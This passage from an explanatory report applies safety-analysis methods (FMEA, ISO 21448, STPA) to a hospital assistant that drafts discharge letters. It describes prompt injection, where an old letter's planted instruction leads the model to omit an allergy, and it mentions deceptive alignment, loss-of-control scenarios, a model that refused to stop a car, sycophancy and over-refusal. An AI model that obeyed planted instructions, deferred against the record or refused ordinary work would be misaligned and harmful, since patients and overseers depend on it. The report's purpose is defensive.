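| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 76% | 75% | 55% |
| MMaDA 8B (diffusion) | 54% | 53% | 37% |

Changing how the model generates text evidently leaves the sinks in place but makes the model depend on them much less. Rulli and colleagues suggest that when a sink is missing, a diffusion model can postpone any token it predicts with low confidence. The models also differ in training, and the researchers chose Llama's sinks in a slightly different way, so the table can't isolate what causes the difference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) suggests that sinks that move may also make generation less stable.

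Even sinks aren't a property of all transformers, because gates largely remove them. A model without ordinary sinks should also avoid the false ones that long runs of one word can produce. It might still repeat itself for other reasons, though. For example, Zhang and colleagues' byte model often got stuck in loops, and the original Qwen3.8 did so in 2 of 10 attempts at one long task.

### Weaknesses from data and reward

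The case against blaming the architecture for fabrication and sycophancy is mainly theoretical. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about rare facts applies to any calibrated model, and the reward formulas contain no term for attention. None of the studies above compared how often a transformer and another kind of model invent facts or flatter users after training on the same text and rewards. A different architecture might learn the same habits faster or slower.

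There is better evidence that training data affects which languages a model handles well. Zhang and colleagues trained their byte model further in only Chinese and English. The resulting model could still copy a sentence in each of 22 languages, but it could translate into and answer questions in only 11 of them without breaking down, while the original could do so in 21. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". The researchers attribute the loss to the languages missing from the further training. This is plausible because the model could still copy sentences in those languages, but they didn't test it by adding the languages back.

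### Instructions and data in one stream

Another weakness is that the system prompt, the doctor's request and the patient's record all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to follow the system prompt and to treat the record as information, but nothing in the calculation enforces the difference.

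This can cause harm without bad intent. A specialist's letter in the record might contain the line "Please leave the old allergy entry out of future letters", written for a secretary years ago. The assistant could follow it and omit the allergy. If somebody puts such text there on purpose, security experts call it prompt injection.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command. In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting the same solution for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

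Testing can't rule it out either, because an attacker can reword a planted instruction in endless ways. If each wording had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried 1,000 wordings would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The NCSC advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of such attacks, mainly by using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. It also recommends that a model that reads someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, a hospital assistant that reads letters from outside should not be able to change records or send anything itself.

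Models have become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that resistance to prompt injection showed the largest improvement over Opus 4.8 among its agentic tests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. However, it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. The gains in resistance came without a separate channel for commands, so they make a successful injection less likely but don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

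State-space, hybrid and diffusion models also receive instructions and data in one sequence, so this weakness isn't unique to transformers. A state-space model even compresses both into the same memory.

### What to retest when the model changes

The table puts the results together. "By argument" marks entries where the reasoning applies to any architecture but no experiment described here compared two.

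| Weakness | Ingredient it comes from | Peculiar to transformers? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with letters and digits | Partly the tokenizer | No | Ordinary code; bytes only reduce letter errors |
| Glitch tokens | Mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's | No | A byte vocabulary; using the same text for both nearly does |
| Attention sinks and false sinks | Attention shares that must add up | Nearly, but some transformers lack them | ReLU attention; gates largely do |
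| Errors in long chains of updates | Fixed number of layers | Nearly, but Mamba shares it | Suitable recurrent layers, or ordinary code |
| Decline on long inputs | Attention or fixed-size memory, position encoding, training text | No | Nothing tested so far; shorter inputs help |
| Fabrication | Pretraining, and grading that rewards guesses | No, by argument | Looking facts up instead of generating them |
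| Different answers to the same input | Random sampling and serving software | No, by argument | Temperature 0 with a fixed order of addition |
| Sycophancy | Ratings and reward | No, by argument | No complete remedy; different training reduces it |
| Following planted instructions | One stream for instructions and data | No, by argument | An enforced separate channel, which current models lack |

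A new version from the same supplier can change any of these ingredients, and one risk can rise while another falls. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 and resists prompt injection better, but invents facts slightly more often. A hospital that upgraded for the better security would therefore have to repeat its test with deleted doses.

A new version sometimes changes the architecture, as when Qwen went from a standard transformer in Qwen3 to a hybrid in Qwen3.5. The hospital should then repeat its tests by length band and count copying errors separately from mix-ups between people, because one may rise while the other falls. If the tokenizer and its training text stayed the same, the old list of troublesome strings is still a good starting point, but the model may have learned to handle some of them.

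Changing suppliers usually changes the tokenizer, the training rewards and the serving software, so the hospital has to repeat the word-list scan, the sycophancy test and the repeated-run test. The limits on what the assistant may do should stay in place whichever model the hospital buys, because every supplier's model processes instructions and data in one stream. For the same reason, a second model from another company could follow the same misleading line in the record, so it is a weak safeguard.

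## Methods for bringing model weaknesses into hazard analysis

A hospital that knows how language models fail still has to apply that knowledge at the right point in its hazard analysis. It can score a list of failure modes, search for circumstances that turn a limitation into a hazard, or work through a list of known weaknesses as part of STPA.

### Scoring failure modes

FMEA, the bottom-up method from the first section, usually also ranks the failures it finds. In the procedure that *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out, the analyst gives every failure mode three scores, commonly from 1 to 10: severity $S$, occurrence $O$ (how likely it is) and detection $D$ (how hard it is to notice). Their product is the risk priority number:

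$$\mathrm{RPN}=S\times O\times D$$

The result is a table sorted by this number, with proposed actions for the risks. Two invented rows for the discharge assistant show what can go wrong:

| Failure mode | $S$ | $O$ | $D$ | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter gives the ward's old telephone number | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 |
| The letter omits a penicillin allergy | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The telephone number ranks above the omitted allergy, which could kill someone. The scores are only ranks, but multiplication treats them as quantities. A death is not 3.3 times as bad as a wasted phone call, and an occurrence score of 9 might stand for a rate a thousand times higher than a score of 2. The scales compress both differences, and not necessarily equally. The order is also fragile. If another analyst gave the allergy a detection score of 10, its product would be 200 and it would move to the top.

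*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, lists subjective scoring among the problems that newer methods try to reduce. It also reports that language models score inconsistently, so a person has to check their scores.

A simple fix is to sort by severity first and use the product only to order rows of equal severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) does something similar for AI agents. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure, but sends every failure in the two most severe classes to a human reviewer. A missing allergy would then get attention however rare it was.

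Scoring is least reliable when nobody knows how often a failure occurs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to deceptive alignment in training on human ratings, where training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the criticality is extreme. On the scale above, the scores might be 10, 2 and 10. Their product is 200, barely more than the score for the old telephone number, and lowering the occurrence score to 1 would halve it.

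### A failure list for AI systems

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose an AI-FMEA with 12 failure modes. They list typical causes, warning signs and controls for each mode but give no scores, so users have to set their own priorities. They assign the modes to four levels: technical components, the working loop of an agent, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents with their governance. The listed causes allow a rough division between the model and its surroundings, which the four levels do not separate.

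| Main source of the causes | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| The model | Sensitivity to small changes in the input; overconfidence; unsupported statements; unsound reasoning |
| The surroundings | Changes in users or data; unsafe actions made possible by excess permissions; tool failures; stale or poisoned memory; tests that reach real systems |
| Both | Planted instructions; information lost between agents; harmful group behaviour among agents |

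Only a third of the entries cover failures that come mainly from the model, and those entries are broad. None mentions tokens, long inputs or sycophancy. An invented dose fits under unsupported statements, whose suggested warning signs include contradictions with the source, but a missing allergy has no obvious place. "Omitted critical facts" is listed as a sign of information lost between agents, and a hospital using a single model would probably skip that row.

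Pan and colleagues' definition of failure may be the most useful part of their work for a hospital. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support and passes the case to a person. So a draft that states "allergy status unclear, please check" is a success when the record really is unclear, although a test that counted only finished letters would mark it as a failure.

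### Harm without a fault

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the methods behind a BMW automated driving system. It explains that fault-based standards suit such systems poorly because they assume the specification is safe and cover only departures from it. For example, if the specification does not mention potholes, the analysis will not cover them.

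It also expects engineers to resolve every error they find. Suppose a car must locate any pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre. No current perception system manages this every time, so enough testing will find a violation. Language models have the same problem, since no repair will bring their error rate to zero.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. A hazard arises when a functional insufficiency combines with a triggering condition. The insufficiency may be in the specification, for example if nobody decided what the assistant should do when the doctor contradicts the record. It may also be in performance, for example if the model overlooks an allergy in a long record. A performance insufficiency is close to an intrinsic weakness, as described in the first section.

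The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. This table numbers the four areas as in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) and adds hospital examples.

| Area | Scenario | Example | Work to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A short record with a clearly marked allergy | Keep the evidence |
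| 2 | Known, hazardous | A misspelt allergy that has gone missing in tests | Change the system and test again |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A combination of entries that nobody has tried | Search with varied and unselected records |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An odd record that the assistant would handle well | None, though testing may move it to area 1 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) links this aim to the standard's sequence of work. Engineers identify triggering conditions, plan the tests, verify that the system handles the known hazards, and look for unknown ones, for example in simulation. They end up with triggering conditions, test results, safety measures, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

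The engineers can also start from a list of language-model weaknesses that others have compiled. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reproduces a passage of the standard that refers to known insufficiencies and triggering conditions "based on external information or lessons learnt", and such a list fits this description well.

Another advantage over fault-based methods is that the analysis does not stop because a human supervises the system. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) examined a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Their fault-based analysis put unintended activation in the lowest class, with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their analysis under ISO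 21448 found a potentially severe hazard, because the perception software could misclassify a road as suitable and the driver could let go of the wheel where the car needed manual steering. For the example, they assumed that this risk was above the acceptable limit and did not measure it. A hospital could make the same mistake by calling its assistant non-critical because a pharmacist checks the letters.

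ISO 21448 is less helpful with numbers. Werling and colleagues complain that it requires engineers to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into targets for its components but stays vague about how. They illustrate one way with three sensors, where the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The researchers estimate their failure probabilities as $p_1=1/1002$, $p_2=2/1002$ and $p_3=3/1002$, which allows for luck in the sample. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or more miss is

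$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many. Independent failures are a plausible first assumption for a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, but much less so for two language models that read the same misleading record. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A hospital therefore can't multiply the error rates of a writing model and a checking model unless it has measured how often both fail on the same record.

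### The specification for AI in cars

Carmakers can add ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it applies to the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts. Hodge and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 sets objectives without prescribing methods to meet them.

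Feakins and colleagues, whose test of spoken car commands included a model that refused to stop, criticise it for devoting only "a few short sections" to value alignment. It defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and what people intend the system to do. The five methods it suggests are adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing.

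A company that buys a finished model can use only some of these methods, mostly testing. Reward modelling requires further training, which is expensive and usually up to the developer. Feakins and colleagues equate value specification with the system prompt, but warn that in safety-critical uses the prompt is an unproven safeguard until someone tests it in context.

The gap matters for sycophancy, which an ordinary accuracy test can miss. Feakins and colleagues base their criticism on car control, but Werling and colleagues found a separate gap in the same specification. The specification assumes that somebody has already worked out what error rates the AI component must achieve.

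### Where text differs from traffic

The BMW system operates only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, and the car can check most of them while driving. A patient's record has no comparable limits, because it can contain any sentence, including an instruction to the model. Test programs for vehicles can choose obstacle positions or light levels from a range, but misleading sentences have no such range.

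Some of the ratings also change meaning. In a car, controllability is the driver's ability to prevent an accident, often within seconds. An error in a discharge letter may harm the patient months later, and someone can prevent the harm only by noticing the error. A correct result is also harder to define for a letter than for pedestrian detection, because many different letters would be acceptable.

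A hospital can reduce these differences by narrowing the task. It could use a fixed letter template and accept only certain languages, document types and record lengths. An ordinary program should be able to check each limit before it calls the model. Such a program can check a record's length but not whether its notes contradict each other, so contradictions have to remain among the triggering conditions.

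### A list of weaknesses inside STPA

The nearest precedent for a combined method also comes from work on cars. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied a safety analysis and a security analysis to five known limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing needs, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. For each limitation, they named a hazard, rated it and set a safety goal. For example, high computing needs can delay perception until it is too late to brake, so the goal is to deliver the information in time.

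The safety and security analyses sometimes disagreed. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, seemed a fairly small problem for safety but a larger one for security, because an attacker could provoke them on purpose. Pavlitska and colleagues also separate limitations due to a network's nature from those due to its "nurture", meaning its data and training. Better training can often fix the second kind, so a list of weaknesses should record where each one comes from.

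Their analysis starts from the limitations, so it can miss a hazard with another cause, such as a pharmacist who never sees the record. The combined method therefore leaves the first three steps of STPA unchanged and uses the list only in the fourth, when the analyst writes loss scenarios. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) proposes a reusable set of AI causes for the same step. The paper covers loss of control over AI systems. In one of its examples, a controller never issues a shutdown command because it misunderstands the situation.

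The method needs the control diagram, the unsafe control actions and a maintained list of weaknesses. Each entry in the list should include the triggering conditions, a test, and the date and model version behind the evidence. The analyst then works in four steps:

1. Mark every control action that the model issues or informs. The assistant issues the draft letter. It informs the pharmacist's approval and the family doctor's prescription, because both people rely on its text.
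2. For each unsafe version of a marked action, ask openly why it might happen, and write down the answers before looking at the list.
3. Go through the list. For each entry, ask whether the weakness could cause the unsafe action, whether its triggering condition can occur in this system, and whether anyone would notice.
4. Write a loss scenario for each entry that applies, with a test or a safeguard. For every other entry, record why it does not apply.

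The result is a table of specific scenarios, tests and safeguards, along with the reasons for leaving entries out. A first version of the list could use these questions:

| Weakness | Question about the control action |
|---|---|
| Token splitting | Does it depend on exact letters, digits or units? |
| Glitch tokens | Can unusual names, codes or field labels reach the model? |
| False attention sinks | Can the input contain long runs of one character or word? |
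| Decline on long inputs | Can the needed fact be far from the request, or among similar facts? |
| Long chains of updates | Does the answer depend on many changes in sequence? |
| Fabrication | Can information that the output needs be missing? |
| Variation between runs | Does anyone assume that a second run will match the first? |
| Sycophancy | Can the user state an opinion or object to the answer? |
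| Over-refusal | Could a proper request resemble one that the model learned to decline? |
| Planted instructions | Can text from outsiders reach the model? |

The pharmacist's approval shows why the list should also cover actions that the model only informs. Suppose the pharmacist is happy with a draft letter except for one long paragraph, and asks for a shorter version of it. The pharmacist may then read only that paragraph in the new draft, assuming that the rest is the same. But the model has rewritten the whole letter and may have omitted an allergy. Analysts can find this scenario by asking the question about variation between runs. The problem comes partly from the model and partly from the pharmacist's assumption, so the hospital could prevent it by having its program highlight every change.

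### Missing entries and irrelevant ones

One objection is that the list will never be complete. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, make a similar point about risk calculations. The usual formula adds up all possible adverse events:

$$R=\sum_{i} f_i c_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often event $i$ happens in a year and $c_i$ is the harm it does each time. The formula needs a complete list of events, which nobody has for systems built on language models, particularly when attackers adapt to the defences.

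The objection is correct, so the list needs another entry, "cause unknown", that the analyst may never dismiss. For every serious unsafe control action, this entry requires at least one safeguard that works whatever went wrong inside the model. To catch the missing allergy, an ordinary program can compare the letter with the allergy field in the record. Where no such program is possible, the hospital has to have a person with access to the record check the model's output, or not use the model for that action.

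A list can also discourage thought, because analysts may feel they have finished once they have answered its ten questions. Asking the open question first is meant to prevent this. None of the works discussed here compares analysts with and without such a list, so the list's benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

The opposite objection is that most entries will be irrelevant to a given system. In a comparable case reported by Gutfraind and Bier, reviewers searched a catalogue of more than 100 ways to reduce risk for remedies for fabrication in one language-model system. They judged 15 per cent of the entries highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or used another 31 per cent. More than half were therefore of little use, yet the review still produced at least 15 new ideas. This was a single project, and one of the reviewers had compiled the catalogue. The catalogue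 also listed remedies rather than weaknesses, so the percentages may not apply to a catalogue of weaknesses.

Irrelevant entries take fairly little time to review if the list is short. Ten weaknesses and 12 unsafe control actions make 120 combinations, which take four hours at two minutes each. Much longer lists need to be grouped, as Hong and colleagues did with the hazards of their trail assistant.

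The analyst should dismiss an entry only if its triggering condition cannot occur or the weakness could not cause the unsafe action. For example, "the model has no access to outside letters" is a good reason because somebody can check it, and check it again after the system changes. The analyst should not dismiss an entry as "very unlikely", for the same reason that Leveson and Thomas distrust guesses about probability.

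### Duties of the developer and the deployer

The hospital cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer does not know that a missing line in a letter could kill a patient. Neither can complete the assessment alone. A sensible division of duties follows from what each can see and change:

| Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Describe known weaknesses and how it tested for them | Define the hazards and the acceptable failure rates |
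| Identify each version and announce changes in advance | Test the complete system on its own kind of input |
| Keep the old version available while customers test the new one | Record which version produced each output |
| Investigate failures that customers report | Limit what the model can do, and report failures |

Developers disclose part of this in system cards, documents that describe a model and its tests. Anthropic's cards for its 2026 models cover sycophancy, fabrication and prompt injection, and several of the results quoted in earlier sections are comparisons with an older Claude model. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss gives the model's vocabulary size. Such information helps a hospital decide what to test first. But the hospital cannot use a statement that sycophancy has "markedly improved" to estimate how often the new model will give way to a doctor who misremembers an allergy.

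The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission began enforcing them a year later.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists model propensities that developers should consider as sources of risk, including a tendency to "hallucinate", misalignment with human intent, and "lack of performance reliability". Developers that sign the Code must describe a model's propensities in a report, explain why its risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

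The hospital needs to know how often the model leaves an item out of a summary. A developer could follow the chapter carefully without ever measuring this, because the chapter is about systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The developer also sends its report to the EU's AI Office, not to customers. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs wrote that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies.

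The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is more useful to deployers. It applies to general-purpose models more widely, with an exception for some open-source ones. A company or hospital that builds a system on such a model can request additional information about the capabilities and limitations that matter for its use. The developer should answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, though it may protect trade secrets. The Code does not specify which weaknesses an answer must cover, so a precise request is likely to work better than a general one. The hospital could ask:

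- which tokenizer the model uses, and whether it has changed since the last version;
- whether the service ever shortens or summarises the input;
- how the developer tested for omissions in long documents, and at what lengths;
- whether a version name always refers to exactly the same model.

### When to repeat the assessment

Test results apply to one configuration of a system. Pan and colleagues write that changing the model, prompt, tools or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence, and they recommend documenting each change and retesting whatever it affects. The EU Code has similar triggers for updating developers' reports, including further training, new tools, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports for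 its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Customers do not receive these reports, so the hospital needs its own triggers for retesting.

| Change | Who learns of it first | What the hospital should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Supplier | The questions on the list and the tests for every serious hazard |
| A new system prompt or setting | Hospital | The tests on complete letters |
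| A new record format or data source | Hospital | The search for triggering conditions, and the tests they affect |
| A new task or group of users | Hospital | The whole STPA, starting with losses and hazards |
| A near miss | Hospital | The scenario concerned, for every similar control action |
| A newly published weakness | Either | One pass through all control actions with the new entry |

The hospital can respond to a new version of the model only if it knows the version has changed. Some services offer both fixed versions and a general name that always leads to the latest one. With the general name, the model can change overnight, and the hospital's records may attribute letters to the wrong version. Tetteh and colleagues identified this misattribution as a hazard in their own tool. The hospital should therefore request a fixed version and save its name with every letter.

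Hong and colleagues treat a model upgrade as a control action, which can be unsafe if it comes too early or too late. People may upgrade too early because they trust the new version's general improvements and do not check how it works with the rest of the system. They may upgrade too late because they lack the tools to judge the new version. In a hospital, an upgrade can be late because the supplier withdraws the old version before the hospital has finished testing the new one. If the supplier gives two weeks' notice and the tests take three weeks, the hospital needs faster tests, a longer notice period in its contract, or a plan for writing letters without the assistant for a week.

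## A worked safety assessment of a hospital assistant

The hospital's assessment starts with UCA-1, the draft that omits a recorded allergy, because this omission could kill a patient.

### Causes from the diagram and causes from the list

The combined method begins with an open question about why the draft might lack the allergy. From the control diagram alone, an analyst could write down several answers without knowing anything about language models:

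- The record system never passes the allergy on, or it loads another patient's record.
- The program that formats the letter cuts the line.
- Two people edit the draft at once, and the program loses one person's change.
- The supplier replaces the model without telling the hospital.

The diagram also shows that the pharmacist would probably miss the omission, because they see the draft and not the record.

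Only then does the analyst turn to the list of model weaknesses.

| Weakness | Trigger in this hospital | Effect | How staff would notice | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token splitting | A nurse types "penicilin" | The model does not recognise the drug | Comparison with the record | Staff pick drugs from a menu | Same record, spelt correctly and wrongly |
| Glitch tokens | A brand name with a barely trained token | The model takes it for another word | Every letter with that name is wrong | Send the generic name too | Copy every name in the drug database |
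| False attention sinks | A scanned form becomes pages of dots | The model may lose the text above them | A flag on pages of one character | Shorten the runs | Dots against ordinary text of equal length |
| Decline on long inputs | A record of 150 visits, with a relative's allergies | The model overlooks the entry or mixes up people | Omissions rise with record length | Cap the length | The same allergy in each length band |
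| Long chains of updates | Staff add, remove and restore an allergy | The letter gives an old status | Conflict with the current status | Take the status from the database | Vary the number of changes |
| Fabrication | The allergy box is blank, but a note describes a reaction | The letter states "no known allergies" | The statement has no source | Require a source for it | Blank boxes with and without such a note |
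| Variation between runs | The pharmacist asks for a shorter paragraph | The new draft drops the allergy elsewhere | Comparison of the two drafts | Highlight every change | Revise each correct draft 20 times |
| Sycophancy | The doctor types "no allergies" | The model follows the doctor | The request contradicts the record | List allergies without the doctor's words | Requests with and without the opinion |
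| Over-refusal | The record describes an overdose | The model declines part of the letter | A required heading is missing | Staff write the letter | Records of overdoses and self-harm |
| Planted instructions | An old letter asks a secretary to leave the allergy out | The model obeys it | Comparison with the record | Insert the allergy line outside the model | Put such requests into test records |
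| Cause unknown | Anything else | The allergy is missing | A program compares letter and database | The program blocks the letter | Delete the allergy from finished drafts |

Top-down analysis supplied UCA-1, the faults in the surrounding software and the fact that the pharmacist could not see the record. The brand name, the dots, the doctor's remark and the secretary's old instruction came only from the list. Long records are a borderline case, because anyone might suspect that a model overlooks things in a record of 150 visits, but few would guess that a relative's allergies make this more likely. This division is a judgement about an invented hospital, and an analyst who uses chatbots every day might think of several of the triggers without the list.

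### How often real drafts leave things out

Omissions are common in AI-written medical documents. Physicians found omissions in 25 of 100 AI-drafted hospital summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2 (Stanford University, 2026). One draft mentioned that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that a nine-day course of treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A physician thought this omission was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers saw no risk.

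Physicians leave things out too. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, ward-round records for poisoning patients averaged 1.45 omissions when GPT-5.1 wrote them and 0.68 when physicians did. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 emergency discharge drafts found six omissions. When six physicians wrote notes by hand for the same six cases, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the draft, which suggests that many of the omitted items probably matter little.

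In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial products wrote from recorded consultations. They verified at least one failure in 31.3 per cent of the notes, and the most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. The researchers work for a company that evaluates AI output. None of these studies measures how often a discharge letter omits a recorded allergy, so the hospital has to assume a rate until it has tested its own assistant.

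### Seventeen omissions a year

Every input in this calculation is an assumption. The hospital sends 200,000 letters a year, and 8 per cent of them draw on very long records. An allergy matters for later treatment in 5 per cent of letters. The model omits the allergy from 1 per cent of those letters when the record is very long and from 0.1 per cent otherwise.

| | Long records | Short records | All |
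|---|---|---|---|
| Letters a year | 16,000 | 184,000 | 200,000 |
| Letters in which an allergy matters | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Omission rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.172% |
| Omissions a year | 8 | 9.2 | 17.2 |

Long records account for 8 per cent of the letters but 47 per cent of the omissions. If the hospital tested only short records, it would apply the 0.1 per cent rate to all 10,000 letters and predict 10 omissions.

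The tenfold difference between long and short records is plausible. Of the open models Roig tested, the best invented answers to 1.19 per cent of trick questions with 32,000 tokens of input, while every model tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers to more than 10 per cent. These errors are fabrications, not omissions, so they support only the general pattern. The 5 per cent figure may be too low for long records, because patients with long histories have usually taken more drugs. If an allergy mattered in 10 per cent of the long-record letters, the total would rise to 25.2 omissions.

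A pharmacist who compares every letter with the record and catches 90 per cent of the omissions misses about 1.7 a year, or one every seven months. This assumes that the cases the model gets wrong are no harder than average for the pharmacist.

### A checker with the same blind spot

Suppose the hospital replaces the pharmacist with a second copy of the model. If that copy overlooks allergies as often as the first, but independently, both fail on

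$$8\times 0.01+9.2\times 0.001\approx 0.09$$

letters a year, which is one every 11 years. But the copy reads the same long record with the same learned numbers. If it catches only half of the omissions, 8.6 remain, nearly a hundred times as many.

Research on models as judges suggests that "half" is a reasonable assumption, even for models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such judges each err on 8 per cent of questions, then whenever one is wrong, the other is wrong with probability

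$$0.08+0.56\times(1-0.08)\approx 0.60$$

so the second judge would catch only about 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes. By the paper's formula, three of these judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Some of the shared errors may come from questions with a debatable official answer, and the experiment does not identify the cause.

Older models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

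Adding a review by a different model can still help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in program code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by the other company's best model did not find significantly fewer, so the gain may have come from using a better model rather than a different one.

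Omissions are especially hard for models to detect. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of model checker on notes that each had one known fault. When the fault was an added or altered fact, the checkers scored the faulty note below the correct version 79 to 94 per cent of the time. When the fault was a missing fact, they did so only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an omission leaves no text for the checker to examine.

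Checkers did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One such prompt detected 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. At that false-alarm rate, the hospital would get roughly 12,000 false alarms a year. But the benchmark covers facts of every kind, and checking for drug allergies alone should be easier.

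Models still make mistakes when the questions are narrow. *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models a checklist of 46 questions about discharge summaries. The best models agreed only moderately with clinicians, and all of them had trouble recognising unclear documentation. An entry such as "?penicillin – rash as a child" is an example of unclear documentation.

### A pharmacist who trusts the draft

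The pharmacist's 90 per cent catch rate is also open to doubt. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a reduction of almost 90 per cent. A wrongly transcribed word is visible on the page, but the review notes that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. If the pharmacist catches 30 per cent of omissions, about 12 a year get through.

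People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers classified 45.5 per cent of the images correctly, down from 82.3 per cent, and inexperienced readers classified 19.8 per cent correctly.

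Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases.

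Both experiments concern diagnosis, which is harder than comparing two lists, but they contained far more errors than the hospital's pharmacists would meet. With 17 omissions in 10,000 relevant letters, a pharmacist could approve several hundred in a row without finding an omission, which would give them good reason to check less carefully.

### How many clean tests are enough

If the assistant omits an allergy with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

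$$e^{-pn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

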